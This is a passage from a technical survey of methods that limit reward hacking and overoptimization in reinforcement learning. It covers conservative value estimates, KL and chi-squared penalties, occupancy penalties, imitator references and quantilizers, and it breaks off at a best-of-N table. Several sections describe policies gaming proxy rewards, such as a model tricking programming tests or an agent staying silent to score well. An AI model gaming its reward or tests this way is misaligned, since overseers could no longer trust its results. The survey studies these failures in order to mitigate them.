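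Offline learning adds another source of error. The backups use only recorded states, but the policy may select actions that the dataset doesn't include for those states, so the network has to extrapolate their values.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a simple algorithm that corrects every backup. The task lasts H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the algorithm works backwards from the end:

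1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. For the current step, use the dataset to estimate each action's reward plus the value of the state it leads to.
3. Subtract a confidence width Γ(s, a), which is larger where the data are thinner.
4. Raise negative results to zero, and cap the others at the most that the remaining steps could pay.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and store that result as the state's value.
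6. Move one step earlier and repeat from step 2.

The stored values include the penalties for later steps, so uncertainty about a later action lowers the estimates of the earlier actions that lead to it. Suppose a learner can either take a certain reward of 0.8 or move on to the choice between A, B and C. With ordinary estimates, the value of moving on is 1.0, so the learner moves on, answers C and earns 0. Subtracting a width of 1/√n for n labels lowers the estimates to 0.54 for B and 0 for C, so the learner takes the 0.8.

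The guarantee requires the widths to be valid, meaning that with high probability no estimate in step 2 is wrong by more than its width. The learned policy's shortfall, which is the best policy's true return minus its own, is then at most

2 · Σ E_π*[ Γ(s, a) ]

where the sum runs over the H steps and the average follows the path of the best policy, π*.

To prove this, Jin and colleagues split the shortfall into three terms. Let ι(s, a) be the value that an exact backup would have given minus the learner's estimate, so that ι is positive when the estimate is too low. For a learned policy π̂ and estimates Q̂, the shortfall equals

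−Σ E_π̂[ι] + Σ E_π*[ι] + Σ E_π*[ Q̂(s, π*) − Q̂(s, π̂) ]

The first term, *spurious correlation*, adds up the overestimates along the learned policy's path. The learner chose that policy using the same data that produced the errors, so this term is the optimizer's curse over many steps. The second, *intrinsic uncertainty*, adds up the errors along the best policy's path, which does not depend on the data. The third, *optimization error*, is never positive if the learner always picks the action with the highest estimated value.

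If the widths are valid, no estimate is too high after the subtraction, so spurious correlation cannot add to the shortfall. No estimate is too low by more than twice its width either, which limits the intrinsic uncertainty to the bound above. In the original one-step choice between A, B and C, the terms are:

| Term | Ordinary estimates | Width of 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 1.00 | −0.16 |
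| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 0.16 |
| Optimization error | −0.30 | 0 |
| Shortfall | 0.70 | 0 |

The bound on the shortfall is 0.32, twice B's width. C's width, which is 1, does not affect the bound because the best policy never answers C.

Jin and colleagues also derive a valid width for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. If K recorded episodes of H steps each cover the best policy's path well, the shortfall is at most proportional to d^(3/2) · H²/√K, ignoring logarithms. They prove that no algorithm can improve on their method except by factors that depend on d and H, though these can be large. Under this bound, a task ten times as long needs 10,000 times as many episodes for the same guarantee. No simple formula gives a valid width for deep networks, so practical methods have to create pessimism in other ways.

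### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs no confidence width. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual training loss:

α · ( E[ log Σ exp Q(s, a) ] − E[ Q(s, a) ] ) + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

The sum runs over all actions, the averages run over the dataset, and the target comes from the Bellman backup. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing the loss lowers the highest Q-values in each state. The next term raises the Q-values of recorded actions. If the network overrates an unrecorded action, the loss lowers its value, and no recorded outcome directly raises it again.

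The reason this produces a lower bound is easiest to see when the learner stores a separate value for every action and the loss pushes down the actions of one policy, π. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · ( π(a|s)/π_data(a|s) − 1 )

where π_data is the policy that collected the data. An action loses value if π takes it more often than π_data did, and gains value if π takes it less often. Averaged over π's own actions, the expression in brackets is the chi-squared divergence, which is never negative. Each backup therefore lowers the policy's value or leaves it unchanged. If α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the final estimate cannot exceed the true value.

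With α = 0.02, the estimated value is 0.7 − 0.02 × 1.56 = 0.67 for the policy that always answers B and 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −0.98 for the policy that always answers C. Both estimates are below the true values, which are 0.7 and 0 respectively.

The lower bound applies to the policy's average value, so CQL can still overrate particular recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues also tested a version that lowers every Q-value because it leaves out the upward push. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, this version underestimated the policy's return by 151, compared with 43 for the full method.

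In 2020 CQL gave some of the strongest results on D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded robot simulations where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Its advantage was greatest on mixed data. On recordings that combined random and expert hopping, it scored 110.5 and the best earlier method 11.1. In the largest simulated mazes, it scored about 15 and all the other methods scored 0. When one policy had produced all the data, CQL usually matched earlier methods or beat them narrowly. On the Atari game Q*bert, with 1 per cent of the available data, it scored 14,012 and the best rival 384. But with 10 per cent of the data, a rival did better on two of the five Atari games tested.

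### The lowest of several estimates

Another approach extends the two-critic method of Fujimoto and colleagues by training N Q-networks and using the lowest estimate in every backup. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, explain why this works as a penalty for uncertainty. If the networks' estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is approximately

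m − σ · Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and π is the number 3.14. The minimum is about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500. Training makes the networks agree on recorded actions, so the penalty falls mainly on unrecorded ones.

The method scored an average of 84.5 on 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 73.7 for An and colleagues' own run of CQL. Its policies also chose a wider range of actions than CQL's. An and colleagues attribute this to the difference in penalties, since an ensemble can leave an unfamiliar action unpenalized if its networks give similar estimates of the action's value.

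This result seems to conflict with measurements by Kumar and colleagues, who found that taking the minimum of several networks failed badly on the hopping robot. On one dataset, the minimum of two networks overestimated the policy's return by 3.7 million, and even the minimum of twenty overestimated it by 24,000. Ensemble size probably explains the difference, because Kumar and colleagues stopped at twenty networks and An and colleagues needed 200 to 500 for several hopping datasets.

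An and colleagues traced this need for many networks to networks that respond almost identically to small changes in an action. Such networks give similar estimates for some actions just outside the data, so taking the minimum barely penalizes those actions. Adding a training term that makes the networks respond differently reduced the number of networks required to fewer than 50 and raised the average score slightly, to 85.2. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning (2026)* still describes the need for a large ensemble as a drawback of the plain minimum.

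Value ensembles, like reward ensembles, can miss errors that all their members share. In the algorithm by An and colleagues, all the networks learn from the same target, so an error in that target can affect all their estimates without making them differ.

### Pessimism about the starting state

Subtracting a width at every step can make a long route look much worse than it is. Suppose a ten-step route is worth 1.5 in total and a one-step alternative is worth 0.8. If each step has a width of 0.1, the long route's estimate falls to 0.5 and the short one's to 0.7, so the learner picks the worse route.

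Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by applying pessimism only to the value of the starting state. For each candidate policy, they consider every value function that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation on the recorded data. They take the lowest starting value that any of these functions gives, and then choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

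π̂ = argmax over π of min over f of f(s₀, π)

Here f(s₀, π) is the value that function f assigns to following π from the starting state s₀.

The gain comes from judging a value function's errors together. Suppose the data allow a total squared error of 0.01 along the ten-step route. Any single step could then be wrong by 0.1, so a method that treats each step separately must subtract 0.1 ten times, for a total of 1. But a function that was 0.1 too low at every step would have a total squared error of 0.1, ten times the limit. Within the limit, the starting value is lowest when the error is spread evenly, at about 0.032 per step, and it is then only 0.32 too low. This leaves the long route with an estimate of 1.18, which is higher than the short route's.

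For linear problems with few actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs fewer samples than pessimistic value iteration by a factor of about d, the number of features. It also requires weaker assumptions about the problem, though the chosen family of value functions must be at least approximately closed under backups.

The main obstacle is computation, because the exact method has to evaluate every candidate policy. Xie and colleagues offer a practical version that alternates between finding a pessimistic value function for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions to which this function assigns high values. In general, the practical version's error bound shrinks with the fifth root of the number of samples, compared with the square root for the exact method. Halving the bound therefore takes 32 times as much data instead of four times as much. Xie and colleagues tested neither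 version on benchmarks.

Later theorists looked for methods that were both efficient and practical. In *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Di, Zhao and colleagues (2023) returned to subtracting a width at each backup and extended the approach to nonlinear functions. Their algorithm gives less weight to noisier observations, and it runs efficiently if the designer can solve certain regression problems. However, they assume that the data cover the whole problem well, whereas Xie and colleagues need good coverage only of the policy they want to match.

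### Too much caution, and no safe way to tune it

Xie and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can do as much damage as too little, because it hides good policies. One dataset in An and colleagues' benchmarks covered a wide range of behaviour because it recorded an expert's entire training on a simulated running robot. A standard algorithm whose only pessimism was taking the minimum of two networks' estimates scored 86.8 on it, compared with 84.5 for the larger ensemble and 76.9 for CQL. But the same algorithm scored close to zero on most of the narrower datasets for the hopping and walking robots, so dropping the extra caution everywhere would be a mistake.

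One reply is to bootstrap less. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines conservative estimates with targets that span several recorded steps, so the targets contain more observed rewards and rely less on the network's own predictions. These targets also keep the estimates closer to the value of the policy that collected the data, which provides some caution without a heavy penalty. Kim and Oh prove that their method reduces excessive pessimism and performs at least as well as that policy. They report that it consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL.

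A second objection is that the right penalty strength is hard to choose. In theory, it depends on quantities that a designer rarely knows, and an offline learner cannot try several settings in the environment and keep the best. Estimating a policy's return from the same data can be unreliable too. The right setting also varies widely between datasets. An and colleagues needed no more than five networks for recordings of a policy's training history, but 500 for one set of recordings from a half-trained hopping policy. Published scores vary as well. On one hopping dataset, CQL scored 48.6 in the original paper and 86.3 when An and colleagues ran it, although differences in setup or data version may account for some of the gap.

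Xie and colleagues answer part of this objection. Some earlier methods made the designer choose how far the policy could stray from the data, trading statistical noise against bias. Xie and colleagues' guarantee holds for the best such trade-off without the designer having to find it. The designer must still set how much Bellman error their method tolerates, and the right amount depends on how well the chosen functions can represent the true values. A designer who can run even a few safe trials is much better off, because the trials measure the return directly.

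### Value functions in language models

Much of this argument does not apply to GRPO, which has no learned value function, so it does no bootstrapping and has no value estimate to lower. A mistaken reward affects the policy directly, and the designer has to correct the reward or limit its effect elsewhere.

PPO learns a value function but uses it mainly as a baseline. Lowering the baseline for a prompt raises the advantage of every answer to that prompt equally, which on average does not change the direction of training. A pessimistic critic can therefore protect the policy only to the extent that PPO bootstraps, meaning that it scores a token by the critic's estimate for the resulting text instead of by the final reward.

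Suppose the critic's estimate before a token is 0.6, and the token commits the model to answer C, which will receive a proxy reward of 1.0. If PPO computes the advantage from the final reward, the advantage is 0.4 and the token becomes more likely, whatever the critic predicts for C. If PPO uses a pessimistic critic that values the text including the token at 0.5, the advantage is −0.1 and the token becomes less likely. PPO can blend the two signals, and the critic offers less protection as the final reward gets more weight.

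A decoder can also use a learned value function to score unfinished answers and continue with the highest-scoring one. This again takes the maximum over noisy estimates. Among ten equally good continuations with errors of up to 0.1, the highest score is too high by 0.08 on average. If developers trained the value function by bootstrapping, the errors can compound as they do in the corridor. The case for pessimism at every backup is weaker if they trained it directly on the rewards of finished answers, because its estimates then do not inherit errors from one another.

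The case for cautious values is stronger when a language model acts over many turns, for example by calling software tools or asking a user questions. Hahami and colleagues' point that the chosen token fixes the next state no longer holds, because the next state also depends on what the tool or the user does. Logs of past sessions, like the robot datasets, record only some of the possible actions. But the experiments behind CQL and Q-ensembles used simulated robots and Atari games, so they are only indirect evidence that the methods would work for language models.

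## The case for caution in the policy

Corrections to rewards and value estimates depend on some sign of where the errors lie, such as a shortage of labels or disagreement between models, so they miss errors that leave no such sign. Researchers who favour caution in the policy assume that nobody can list every error in a reward. A designer can still limit the harm from all of them by keeping the system close to behaviour that people already know to be acceptable.

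The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar reason for the KL penalty in RLHF: without it, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

### What the KL penalty guarantees

Keeping the divergence from the reference policy small limits every behaviour that is rare under that policy, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in a million attempts. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.1 can give it at most 1.2 per cent of the time, and one with a divergence of 1 at most 9.5 per cent, whatever the reward function. A policy with a finite divergence never gives an answer that the reference policy has no chance of giving.

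*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also justifies the KL penalty by showing that the KL-regularized optimum is a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. In the three-answer example, C has a prior probability of 0.01, which its high score has to outweigh.

At β = 0.1 it nearly does. The reward multiplies A's reference probability by e⁵, B's by e⁷ and C's by e¹⁰. The products are 89, 428 and 220, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.12, 0.58 and 0.30.

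The true reward peaks at 0.589 near β = 0.28, barely above the reference policy's 0.573, and then collapses as the policy shifts toward C. C's lead over B in proxy reward (0.3) is larger than B's lead over A (0.2), so once the penalty is weak enough for B to replace A, C soon replaces B as the penalty weakens further. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a designer who sees only that reward cannot tell where the peak is.

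The KL penalty does better than a margin for scarce labels if raters have mistakenly given C fifty top scores. A system with only the margin would then always answer C and earn 0, whereas one with a KL penalty at β = 0.3 would earn 0.589.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The protection is only useful if large gains in proxy reward require a large divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Their theorem has two conditions:

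- Under the reference policy, the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite average.
- Each action leads to a certain next state, and the reward depends only on the final state, as when a language model writes an answer and a reward model scores the finished text.

However high the target, some policy then has an average proxy reward above it and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than its average under the reference policy.

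The proof works by raising the total probability of answers that score above a threshold t. Average reward rises by roughly the added probability times t. The penalty is roughly the added probability times the logarithm of how many times more common those answers become. When rewards have a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so a high enough threshold makes the penalty negligible.

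For example, suppose an answer from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises this probability to 1/√t.

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

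If the high scores are errors on answers of ordinary quality, the true reward is the same in every row. No choice of β helps, because the proxy reward minus β times the divergence grows without limit. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same change would produce a divergence of 9.7 in the first row and 100 in the second, about as large as the gain in proxy reward.

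Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined one reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model and found that they were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more damaging ones may exist.

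The theorem does not apply to a bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail check. But bounding a reward can introduce its own errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with clipped profits, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Ordinary reward hacking can also happen with light-tailed errors. In the three-answer example, no score exceeds 1, yet the true reward collapses at β = 0.05. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise an unbounded true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Answer C violates independence because its large error comes with low quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why light-tailed reward models still suffer from overoptimization, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for RLHF's success.

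### Chi-squared penalties

One reply is to keep the caution in the policy but charge more for large departures. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose an objective that can be written as

E[r(x, y)] − (β/2) · χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

where χ² is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from π, minus 1.

They choose this divergence because it limits how wrong the reward model can be about a new policy. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, for any policy π,

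average error under π ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref))

In the example, only C's score is wrong. It is off by 1, and C has a reference probability of 0.01, so ε² is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. The bound is 0.16 for the policy that always answers B and 1.0 for the policy that always answers C, which equals that policy's actual error. The KL divergence grows too slowly to give such a bound. It is five times as large for C as for B, while the chi-squared divergence is 63 times as large.

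The same inequality helps with heavy tails, because a policy's gain in average proxy reward cannot exceed √χ² times the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. If this standard deviation is finite, a policy with almost no chi-squared divergence has almost no gain. The policy in the first row of the heavy-tail table has a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000.

As long as no probability would fall below zero, the optimum is

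π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (1 + (r(x, y) − r̄)/β)

where r̄ is the reference policy's average proxy reward, 0.583 in the example. An answer's probability therefore rises in a straight line with its reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. Once the penalty is weak enough, the worst answers drop to zero and the others share their probability.

| β | P(C), KL | P(C), chi-squared | True reward, KL | True reward, chi-squared |
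|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.589 | 0.596 |
| 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.052 | 0.467 | 0.643 |
| 0.05 | 0.910 | 0.084 | 0.063 | 0.642 |

The chi-squared penalty does best at β = 0.083, where the true reward is 0.658. It also does much less damage when β is too small. But it still relies on C being rare under the reference policy and would do little about an error in a common answer.

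Huang and colleagues implement this idea in χPO, an algorithm that modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log z as an answer's reward, where z is the ratio π/π_ref, and adjusts the policy until preferred answers have higher rewards than rejected ones. χPO replaces log z with z + log z. The added z produces the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm keeps a KL penalty because the derivation requires every probability to stay above zero. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the KL optimum can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000, while the χPO optimum can multiply it by no more than about 11.

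With a well-chosen β, and ignoring constants that depend on the range of rewards, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most about

√( C* · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C* is 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref). For the policy that always answers B, C* is 2.56. The bound does not depend on the value of 100 for C, so this is a single-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues show that DPO lacks such a guarantee. A large β holds back good policies by about β · C*, while a small β allows overoptimization of about ε²/β. The β that best balances these errors depends on C*, which the designer does not know. A default β gives a weaker bound, with C* outside the square root. The proof also assumes that the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward,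 so it does not cover raters who are consistently wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing online posts with a one-billion-parameter model. A larger language model judged each summary against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
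| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. χPO has an advantage when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker, where overoptimization is worst. This is a preliminary test on one task, and χPO also got worse with four passes at β = 0.05.

### Penalizing the states visited

In a task with many steps, a policy can choose nearly the same actions as the reference policy and still end up in very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy sets insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time takes nearly the same actions, but the patient's glucose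 drifts far outside the healthy range.

They therefore penalize differences in *occupancy*, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Their analysis assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy. If σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy, then

true gain / σ ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

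where both gains are relative to the reference policy and χ² compares occupancies. Maximizing the right-hand side means maximizing the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple is σ̃√(1 − ρ²), so a proxy that tracks the true reward closely needs a lighter penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same assumption about correlation.

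In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.59. The bound guarantees that always answering B raises the true reward by at least 0.018, and the actual gain is 0.127. For always answering C, the bound is −0.79, so it does not guarantee an improvement, and the true reward falls by 0.573. A designer could not compute ρ this way in practice, because it requires the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference in occupancy by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The table compares the resulting true rewards in three simulators. Higher (less negative) rewards are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

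| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Penalizing actions prevented the collapse in every task, but made no real improvement on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalizing occupancy closed most of the gap to the ideal result for glucose, but little of it for the pandemic. These results use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward for each method, so they probably overstate what a designer could achieve without access to that reward.

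For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when developers train language models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

### References that imitate

All these penalties depend on the reference policy being trustworthy. For a language model, the reference is usually a network trained to imitate human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

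Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a small probability because its data cannot rule the action out. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to many such actions, especially simple ones, and reinforcement learning can train the policy to take whichever earns the most reward.

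Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses include every computable explanation of its data. Once something unprecedented has happened, some policy gets almost the maximum reward while its KL divergence from the imitator is limited mainly by the length of the shortest programs that describe the reward and the event. This limit does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data raises it only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

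An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested for the same effect. An agent played a teacher and received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With a total KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing in return. Most of the KL divergence from this silence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost none. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's conversations as better 89 per cent of the time.

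Even with a divergence budget of 10, the trained policy produced many empty turns. A policy with that budget can always do something that the reference policy does only once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. They advise developers to track the divergence over a whole conversation, because the average per token can look small even when the behaviour changes completely.

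One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which takes several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, an imitator that averaged them equally would take it about 0.4 per cent of the time, while the pessimistic imitator never would. When the minimum probabilities across all actions add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, a policy's divergence from the people is no greater than its divergence from this imitator.

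Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic. The Mixtral experiment also only partly supports the theory, since silence was a simple behaviour that happened to score well under a crude reward.

### Who still uses a KL penalty

The KL penalty remains standard in RLHF, but developers who train reasoning models on automatically checked answers often weaken or drop it. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open-source training system, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. It also checks final answers by rule instead of using a learned reward model, which it describes as prone to reward hacking. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, adds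 that the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference model takes too much computation.

Other developers keep the penalty but set β to 0.001. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), a report on a Polish language model, does so to keep updates stable while training on 12,000 mathematics problems. *Euston* (2026) uses the same value when training a model to stop agreeing with false mathematical statements, and notes that such a weak penalty makes it essential to check whether the model's general abilities have suffered.

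For a reward of 0 or 1, β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of an answer marked correct by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the optimum contains practically no answers marked wrong. The penalty still affects how often each answer marked correct appears. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the optimum as the starting policy tilted by the reward, so answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. Suppose the reference policy solves a programming task honestly in 10 per cent of attempts and tricks the tests in 0.1 per cent. At the optimum, the trained policy tricks them about 1 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't favour honest solutions over tricks that pass the tests. But with a coefficient this small, the pull towards the original proportions is weak, and training may never reach the optimum.

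Dropping the penalty also removes the objective's only link to the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it already had. *APO* (2025) found evidence of this in models that reason about images. Without the penalty, a model scored higher on a mathematical reasoning test for most of training but consistently lower on general benchmarks.

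A stronger penalty can reduce such losses without preventing them. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model learned to move to a target viewpoint. Its success rate was 24.8 per cent before reinforcement learning. Training with GRPO cut the rate to 15.0 per cent with the penalty weight β at 0.05, and to 9.4 per cent with β at 0.01.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) sets the strength of the divergence penalty separately for each kind of task, and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. It also corrects a common estimator of the divergence that can give enormous weight to tokens the current policy has made rare. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that some ways of estimating the divergence and adding it to the reward or the loss make training unstable, but that the penalty can steady asynchronous training, in which a model learns from answers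 that an older version of it produced.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues against dropping the KL penalty in long training runs, because it stabilizes learning, keeps outputs varied and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards. As training continues, however, the penalty can outweigh the reward and nearly stop learning. To address this, the developers periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy.

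Each replacement of the reference lets the policy move further from the original model. If every stage of training reaches its optimum, three stages at β = 0.3 give the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1, and C's probability in the example rises to 0.30. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes this equivalence but reports that replacing the reference worked better in RLHF than lowering β on a matching schedule. The paper's explanation is that each new reference keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has proved accurate. It also proposes gradient regularization as a defence against reward hacking.

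Some training methods penalise divergence from a policy that nobody has vetted. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without its KL penalty failed on tasks with rare rewards, and its errors increased as training went on. But these models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured divergence from the recent version of the model that had generated the training samples. Such a penalty stabilises learning but does not keep the policy close to behaviour that anyone has judged acceptable.

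## The case for caution in decoding and sampling

A designer who places caution in the policy must choose its strength before training, and must retrain the model if that choice is wrong. Caution in decoding leaves the model's weights unchanged and limits how hard a selection rule searches for a high proxy reward. The designer can change that limit between requests, set it separately for each prompt, or remove it.

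This also works where training is impossible, because selection needs only the model's outputs and a way to score them. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, note that many language models are available only through a commercial interface and others cost too much to fine-tune. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add that a selection rule can keep adapting as developers change what they want from the model.

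### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an early rule of this kind, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the trusted distribution. With q = 1 it copies the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

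Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies any action's probability by at most 1/q. If costs are never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even for costs that nobody has thought to measure. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent has at most ten times the trusted distribution's expected cost, and no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better.

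In the three-answer example, C ranks first, B second and A third.

| q | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.573 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.683 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.630 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At q = 0.4 the quantilizer beats the best results of the KL penalty (0.589) and the chi-squared penalty (0.658). It uses only the ranking, so the size of C's lead has no effect, and B and C both become 2.5 times as likely. But the designer can't tell from the proxy rewards that 0.4 is the right fraction.

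*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the guarantee in terms of reward, treating the true reward as the sum of the proxy reward and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no less than −k under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. In the example, the hidden part is −1 for C and 0 otherwise, so k is 0.01. At q = 0.1, the proxy reward is 0.73 and the guaranteed true reward is 0.63, which is exactly what the quantilizer earns.

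The guarantee disappears if the proxy can underestimate the true reward without limit. Some trusted actions may then have large hidden benefits that offset the large hidden harms of others, and the quantilizer may discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. Carey proves that in this case only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In one, a pinball player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

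MIRI lists repeated decisions as a weakness. The bound covers only one choice, and ten successive choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely. Carey avoids this by treating a whole policy as a single action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where the trusted distribution would come from. For a language model, the usual choice is the model before reinforcement learning. That model has the problem Cohen and colleagues found with imitators, which can give some probability to actions that no trusted person would take.

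### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is much more common than quantilization. In the example, it returns C if any of the N samples is C, A if all of them are A, and B otherwise.

| N | P(C) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
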